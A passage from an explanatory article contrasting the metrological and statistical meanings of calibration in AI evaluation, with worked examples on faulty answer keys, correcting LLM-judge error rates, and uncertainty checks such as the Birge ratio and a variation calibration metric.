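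In psychometrics, the science of mental testing, calibrating a test item means using people's responses to estimate how hard the item is and, in many statistical models, how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. Researchers do the same with AI benchmarks, with AI models as the test-takers. Like instrument calibration, this relates responses to a scale, but the scale comes from the test-takers' own results rather than from an independent standard.

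Software companies use the word in their own way. *Encyclopedia Evalica*, a glossary from the vendor Braintrust, defines calibration as adjusting a judge or scorer to align with human judgment. In the VIM's terms, that is adjustment, not calibration.

Even the narrower phrase "uncertainty calibration" has several meanings in machine learning. According to *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024), some researchers use it for ordinary probability calibration, some for checking a model's estimates of its own uncertainty, and others for testing whether a model's confidence falls by a suitable amount as its input gets worse.

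### Two inferences that fail

A well-calibrated model can still have a benchmark score that is a poor measurement, because the quality of the measurement depends on the test, and the model is the thing being measured. Someone who confuses the two main senses of calibration might miss this. A patient who can guess their own temperature to a tenth of a degree has not calibrated the clinic's thermometer. Likewise, a model's stated probabilities can match how often it is right even if the benchmark has a faulty answer key or contains questions that the model saw in training. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that more than 100 participants discussed at a conference on AI safety, says that current approaches to measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision.

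The reverse inference, from a trustworthy benchmark to trustworthy confidence, also fails, because a sound test can be given to a model whose confidence is unreliable. A test with a flawless answer key, a representative set of questions and a well-established uncertainty could show that a model is right 60% of the time, and the model could still state 99% confidence in every answer. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, notes that even highly accurate models often produce unreliable probabilities.

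### A faulty answer key

A single experiment can be calibrated in one sense but not the other. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, states 90% confidence each time, and is actually right on 900 of them. Its stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the answer key used to score it is wrong on 100 questions.

If the key's errors are independent of the model's and never give it credit for a wrong answer, the key marks one in ten of the model's 900 right answers as wrong. The model then scores 810, so its accuracy appears to be 81%, and errors in the key alone make it look overconfident by nine percentage points.

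The result depends on where the faulty keys fall:

| Questions with faulty keys | Score | How the model looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread independently of the model's errors | 81% | Overconfident by 9 points |
| Only questions the model gets right | 80% | Overconfident by 10 points |
| Only questions it gets wrong, and the key has a different wrong answer | 90% | Calibrated |
| Only questions it gets wrong, and the key has the same wrong answer | 100% | Underconfident by 10 points |

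The last row is extreme, but a milder version is plausible if the model learned from the same mistaken sources that the question writers used.

A bigger test doesn't help. With 1,000 questions, chance alone would move a calibrated model's score by about one percentage point, so a nine-point gap already looks conclusive, and it would look even more so with 10,000.

Recalibration would make matters worse. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes a common method, isotonic regression, which replaces a model's confidence with the accuracy observed at that level. Applied here, it would change every 90% to 81%. The ECE against the faulty key would fall from 0.09 to zero, but the model would be underconfident when measured against the correct answers. Checking the key would help. In the independent case, an expert who rechecked only the 190 answers marked wrong would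 find all 100 faulty keys, because the model's answer was marked wrong on every question with a faulty key.

### Official definitions

AI glossaries do little to separate the meanings. The most ambitious is NIST's, described in *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023). It collected 511 terms and gave 218 of them at least two definitions, sometimes because people used a term in several ways. Under "accuracy", it lists both an instrument's ability to approach a true value and a classifier's percentage of correct predictions. NIST's *Glossary* page, which still offers it as a beta spreadsheet, states that the goal is not to declare one meaning for each term. Readers can therefore use the glossary to find out what a word might mean, but it doesn't tell writers which meaning to use.

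Other official lists omit the word. The AI lexicon of the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office has no entry for calibration. The second edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* added 13 terms and amended 24, none of them calibration, and the only term in its measurement section is accuracy. The arc42 software-quality glossary, which is not an official standard, defines calibration as the match between a system's stated certainty and how often its outputs are correct.

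The instrument sense of calibration has much more institutional support. ISO told the JCGM in January 2026 that 454 standards refer to the VIM. An AI measurement standard that takes its vocabulary from the VIM will use "calibration" in the instrument sense, even if the engineers who apply the standard are used to the probability sense.

The JCGM's working group on measurement uncertainty held a workshop on AI during its November 2025 meeting. A main conclusion was that the metrology and AI communities need a shared AI terminology. Participants also stressed that uncertainty is relevant when AI systems classify things. The published minutes don't single out "calibration" or describe any mistake caused by the lack of shared terms.

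### Does context settle it?

Context usually makes the meaning of "calibration" clear, as it does for most words with two senses. There is good evidence for this, some of it from metrology. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (2024) discusses cross-calibrating sensors and learning a measurement model from calibration data, which can only be the instrument sense. *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation* (2026), a product of a European metrology project, uses the statistical sense, as its title makes clear. Lane likewise writes "probability calibration" in full.

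Context is less helpful for telling the two meanings of calibration apart in AI benchmarking, because a measuring procedure and a model that states probabilities can appear in the same sentence. "We calibrated the evaluation" could mean that someone checked the answer key, compared an LLM judge with human graders, reweighted the categories or rescaled the model's confidences, and each of these would justify a different conclusion.

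Even so, no one appears to have published work tracing an error in AI evaluation to the two meanings of "calibration". Such an error would be hard to trace, because it would probably be a reader trusting a number too much, not a visible miscalculation. The swapped values in Yu and colleagues' table are a real error, but they look like a copying slip that could have happened whatever the column was called.

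## Where the two kinds of calibration connect

The two kinds of calibration have some structure in common, despite the confusion their shared name causes. Mark Levene, a scientist at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national metrology institute, compares them in *Calibration in machine learning*. He compares a laboratory's calibration certificate, which lists the values of the device and the standard with the uncertainty, to a reliability diagram, in which the observed frequency "acts as a reference probability".

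### Frequencies as the reference

The comparison extends to both steps of the VIM's definition:

| Instrument calibration | Probability calibration |
| --- | --- |
| Value of a measurement standard | Share of answers that are right |
| Indication | Stated confidence |
| First step: relate standards to indications | Reliability diagram |
| Second step: a relation for getting results from indications | Recalibration map |

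The model in the earlier example was right on 48 of 60 answers given with a confidence of 0.9, and on 26 of 40 given with 0.6. Comparing stated confidence with results in this way is the first step of calibration. The second is to form a rule from the comparisons, here "read 0.9 as 0.80, and 0.6 as 0.65". Temperature scaling also converts stated confidences into corrected ones, using a one-parameter curve. A user can apply the rule without changing the model, just as the thermometer's owner applied a formula to its readings. If a developer builds the rule into the model, that is an adjustment in the VIM's terms.

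The analogy is weakest in its reference. The technician's bath had a standard uncertainty of 0.02 °C, backed by a chain of comparisons. The 0.80 comes from a sample of 60 answers, so its standard uncertainty is about 0.05, and reducing that tenfold would take 100 times as many answers. A bigger sample also would not correct errors in the answer key. In Levene's weather example, the reference is the share of runs of a weather simulation that end in rain. If the simulation is biased, a model could match that share perfectly and still be wrong about real rain.

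A second laboratory can remeasure a gauge block, but nobody can observe the true probability of a single case. The only available reference is the frequency in a group of cases, and every case belongs to many groups. A model might be right on 70% of all the answers it gives with a probability of 0.7, but on only 50% of those about chemistry. The data don't determine which group to use for judging a particular chemistry answer.

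Both kinds of calibration can go out of date. Thermocouples, a type of temperature sensor, drift when exposed to great heat. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* describes an NPL thermocouple with a small metal ingot inside. The reading levels off while the ingot melts, and since the melting temperature is known, the user can recalibrate the sensor in place. NPL built a machine-learning model to detect when the reading levels off. A language model's confidence has no built-in reference point like this, so someone has to label new answers as right or wrong to find out whether it has drifted.

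The two kinds of calibration also work in opposite directions. A technician chooses a bath temperature and then looks at the reading. Researchers can't choose a question whose true probability is 0.7 and present it to a model, so they sort answers by confidence and then look at the outcomes. A reliability diagram therefore starts from the reading and ends at the reference, the reverse of the VIM's first step. The direction matters a lot when the mix of cases changes, but makes no difference while the mix stays the same.

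### Two ways to correct an LLM judge

An LLM judge, a language model that grades the outputs of other models, can be calibrated in either direction. Suppose that human labels show that a judge passes 90% of good answers (its sensitivity) and fails 80% of bad ones (its specificity). It then grades two batches of 1,000 answers:

| Batch | Verdict | Good answers | Bad answers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
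| 50% good | Pass | 450 | 100 | 550 |
| 50% good | Fail | 50 | 400 | 450 |
| 20% good | Pass | 180 | 160 | 340 |
| 20% good | Fail | 20 | 640 | 660 |

In the first batch, 450 of the 550 passes are correct, and so are 400 of the 450 fails. If the judge gives each pass a confidence of 0.82 and each fail 0.89, its probabilities are calibrated. The implied probability that an answer is good is 0.82 after a pass and 0.11 after a fail. Over the batch, these probabilities average 50%, which is the true share of good answers, while the raw pass rate is 55%.

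In the second batch, the same confidences imply that 35% of the answers are good, but only 20% are. The judge behaves as before, but a pass is now right only 180 times in 340 because there are many more bad answers for the judge to pass by mistake. The probability that an answer is good given the verdict depends on how common good answers are, even when the probability of the verdict given the answer's quality does not.

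Starting from the error rates avoids the problem. The judge passes 20% of bad answers and 90% of good ones, so:

pass rate = 0.20 + 0.70 × share of good answers

This has the same form as the thermometer's formula, with an offset and a slope, and one solves it in the same way. For the second batch, (0.34 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 20%. The general version is:

share of good answers = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

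In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges. They compared five estimators in simulations that varied the share of good answers in the human-labelled set while keeping the judge's error rates fixed, and only this formula remained unbiased.

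One of the other methods, the basic form of prediction-powered inference, adds the average difference between the human and judge labels (human minus judge) to the raw pass rate. With labels from the first batch, it would estimate the second batch's pass rate at 0.34 − 0.05 = 0.29, or 29%. When the mix is stable, though, methods of this family can be the better choice. Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that a refined version uses the data more efficiently than the Rogan–Gladen formula.

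The formula estimates a share for a whole batch and doesn't identify which of the 340 passes are mistakes. Calibrated confidences do help with individual answers, and one can recalculate them from the corrected share and the error rates. If 20% of the answers are good, the confidence should be 180/340 = 0.53 in a pass and 640/660 = 0.97 in a fail. Instrument calibration therefore repairs probability calibration, without new human labels as long as the error rates still hold.

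### What the correction costs

The error rates are themselves estimates. Suppose they came from 100 good and 100 bad answers that people had labelled. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives the 20% estimate a 95% interval of about ±10 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 100 bad answers, which are used to estimate the specificity. Having the judge grade a million answers instead of 1,000 would narrow the interval only to ±9 points, much as averaging more readings couldn't remove the uncertainty of the technician's bath.

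The alternative is to skip the judge and average the human labels. Lee and colleagues' result implies that, for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, correction can beat this only if both are above about 85%, even with unlimited judged answers. They tested seven recent judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and none was good enough for correction to beat averaging the human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges.

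The correction formula has nothing to scale up when the reported failure rate is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for AI agents that carry out transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and it reported no failures for one batch. If the user knew that the judge would catch each failure with a probability of 0.2, zero reports in 1,000 independent cases would still suggest a true failure rate below about 1.5%. But learning that probability requires human labels, and without them a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate.

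### When the error rates change

The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new answers as on the labelled ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. The study used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. It estimated the model's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) from 164 labelled pairs, then applied those estimates to 65,704 pairs.

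If the specificity of the judge in the example fell from 0.80 to 0.70 on a new model's answers, it would pass 420 of 1,000 answers when only 200 were good. Correcting with the old error rates would then give an estimate of (0.42 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 31% good answers instead of 20%. Phillips and colleagues' micrometer had the same limitation, because calibrating it on flat blocks didn't calibrate it for balls.

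Fiedler shows how badly this can go when comparing two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. These were the estimated differences, in points:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
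| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Refined prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse, and its 95% intervals lay entirely below zero even though the true difference was positive. Using separate error rates removed this false certainty, but the intervals were about 100 points wide. Only prediction-powered inference got the sign right, and its estimate was about three times the true difference.

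Much of this comes from the formula's denominator, known as Youden's index. It was 0.70 for the judge in the worked example. For Gemma 3's biology answers it was 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. Dividing by 0.09 makes any error in the numerator about eleven times larger. When the index is zero, the judge is no better than chance and the formula is undefined, so *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) assumes that the judge is better than chance.

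Fiedler recommends reporting the index for each model, along with the difference between models. A small difference in the index doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will compare the models accurately. In mathematics, that difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the models were actually within 0.3 points of each other. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, with intervals that excluded zero.

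### Stated uncertainties as probability claims

The thermometer's result was 37.00 ± 0.11 °C, with a coverage probability of about 95%. One can check this probability claim much as one checks a weather forecaster's, by collecting many such intervals, waiting for more accurate values of the same quantities and counting how many intervals contain the corresponding value. Out of 100 independent intervals, about 95 should, give or take two. If only 70 do, the laboratory is overconfident, even if it compared all its instruments with excellent standards.

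When no better values exist, metrologists can compare results with one another. To calculate the Birge ratio, named after the physicist Raymond Birge, they divide each result's distance from the weighted mean by its standard uncertainty, square these numbers and add them up, divide the sum by the number of results minus one, and take the square root. Suppose four laboratories report 10.0, 10.1, 10.4 and 10.5, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.1. The squares add up to 17, and √(17/3) is about 2.4. A ratio near 1 would mean the scatter matches the stated uncertainties, so the laboratories' uncertainties look less than half as large as they should be.

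*CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (Mohr, Taylor and Newell, 2012) uses the ratio to check the data behind the official values of the constants. In an initial fit for the 1986 values, the ratio was 1.89, and the compilers multiplied the uncertainties by that factor, which amounts to recalibrating them. But the ratio detects only disagreement between measurements. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light converged on a value about 17 km/s below the one accepted today, and a shared error like that does not raise the ratio.

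The historical record suggests that physicists are often overconfident. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986, reprinted 2002) applied the psychologists' idea of calibration to physicists. Baruch Fischhoff had also worked on the 1982 review of the calibration of human judgment. Henrion and Fischhoff compared old measurements of constants with newer, more precise ones and counted how often the new value was more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old. If the stated uncertainties are sound and the errors are normally distributed, this should happen about 2% of the time. New values often fell outside the old error bars. People also do badly when asked for a range they are 98% sure contains the true value, typically missing it 20% to 45% of the time.

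Repeated readings reveal an instrument's scatter but not a fault that affects every reading. In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, W. J. Youden observed that two laboratories' values for a constant almost always differed by many times their stated errors. He joked that the stated errors had no more to do with the real ones than "the neatness of the laboratory" did. Youden's index, which is used to describe LLM judges, is named after him.

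Bailey (2016) made a much larger check, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. A normal distribution predicts differences of more than five standard deviations in about one in two million comparisons. Such differences were up to 100,000 times as common as that, so at worst they made up several percent of comparisons. A laboratory's 95% interval may therefore be only slightly too narrow while its claims about rare, large errors are badly wrong.

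### The same test for machine-learning models

Many models predict a number with an uncertainty. In *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, Pernot (2023) tests these uncertainties with the mean of the squared z-scores, which is closely related to the Birge ratio. A prediction's z-score is its error divided by its stated uncertainty. If the uncertainties are right on average, the mean of the squared z-scores is close to 1.

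Pernot's example is a neural network that predicted the energies of 13,885 molecules, with uncertainties that its developers had already recalibrated. The mean squared z-score was 0.96, close to the ideal value of 1. Pernot sorted the molecules by mass into 100 bins and computed a 95% confidence interval for the mean squared z-score in each bin. About 95 of the intervals should have contained 1, but only 60 did. The mean was around 0.5 for many of the lighter molecules, so their stated uncertainties were about 1.4 times too large (1/√0.5). The uncertainties for heavier molecules were slightly too small.

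Sorting by stated uncertainty, as a reliability diagram does, would have hidden most of this miscalibration, because 86 of the 100 bins passed that test. A chemist who works only with light molecules needs to check the uncertainties for that group. It is impossible to check each molecule's uncertainty with finite data, so the user has to decide which groups matter.

A study that uses a machine-learning model to calibrate an instrument involves both kinds of calibration. In *An Uncertainty-Aware Kernel-Based Method for Regression*, Bottacin and Pennecchi (2026) trained models to calibrate a mass flow controller, a device that regulates the flow of a gas or liquid. One established type of model, the Gaussian process, gave uncertainties 10 to 1,000 times smaller than those of the measurements used for the calibration. Fitting a curve averages out some error, but reducing it a thousandfold this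 way would take about a million independent measurements, so those uncertainties are hard to believe.

Their own method accounts for errors that measurements share. In a simulation with known true values, the method's errors were never more than 0.65 times the expanded uncertainty, while those of rival methods reached nearly eight times. The new method was therefore not overconfident in the simulation, though its intervals may have been wider than necessary.

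### Class probabilities as the uncertainty of a category

These checks apply to quantities, and the current VIM doesn't count sorting things into categories as measurement. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, propose a way to bring classifiers into metrology. They would use the list of class probabilities to describe uncertainty about a category, just as a probability distribution over possible values describes uncertainty about a measured quantity.

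Later calculations can then use the probabilities. Suppose a satellite classifier gives a plot of land a 70% chance of being forest and a 30% chance of being grassland, and that the plot would store 100 tonnes of carbon as forest or 20 as grassland. The expected amount of carbon is 76 tonnes, with a standard uncertainty of about 37 tonnes. If the classifier reported only "forest", the estimate would be 100 tonnes, with no stated uncertainty.

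The figure of 76 tonnes is right only if the 70% is well calibrated. If only half of the plots with that forecast are forest, the expected store is 60 tonnes. Under NPL's proposal, a statement of uncertainty in the metrological sense is therefore trustworthy only if the probabilities behind it are calibrated. Bilson and colleagues list several reasons the probabilities can be wrong, including mislabelled training data, inputs that don't determine the class, the choice of model and noise in new inputs.

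ECE is a poor tool for checking such a list because it uses only the top probability. NPL's *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation* offers a replacement, the Variation Calibration Error (VCE). The researcher sorts the class probabilities for each prediction from largest to smallest. Within each bin, the researcher averages the sorted lists and finds how often the true class ranked first, second, third and so on. The researcher then calculates the spread of the average list and of the observed shares, using a measure such as entropy, scaled to be 0 for complete certainty and 1 when all classes are equally likely. VCE is the average gap between the two values, weighted by bin size, and it equals ECE when the measure is the top probability.

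Suppose the predictions in a bin average 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the first-, second- and third-ranked classes, and those classes are correct in 70%, 30% and 0% of cases. The ECE gap is zero, but the VCE gap is 0.17, the difference between the normalized entropies of the predicted and observed distributions (0.73 and 0.56).

An older metric compared a prediction's entropy directly with the error rate, which doesn't work because the two can differ even when a model is perfectly calibrated. With two classes and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the entropy is 0.47 but the error rate is 0.1. In NPL's simulations of perfectly calibrated predictions, VCE shrank towards zero as the sample grew to ten million, while the older metric did not.

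Those tests used only artificial data, and VCE can also miss errors because entropy ignores order. If the true class ranked second in 10% of cases and third in 20%, the reverse of the prediction, VCE would still be zero.
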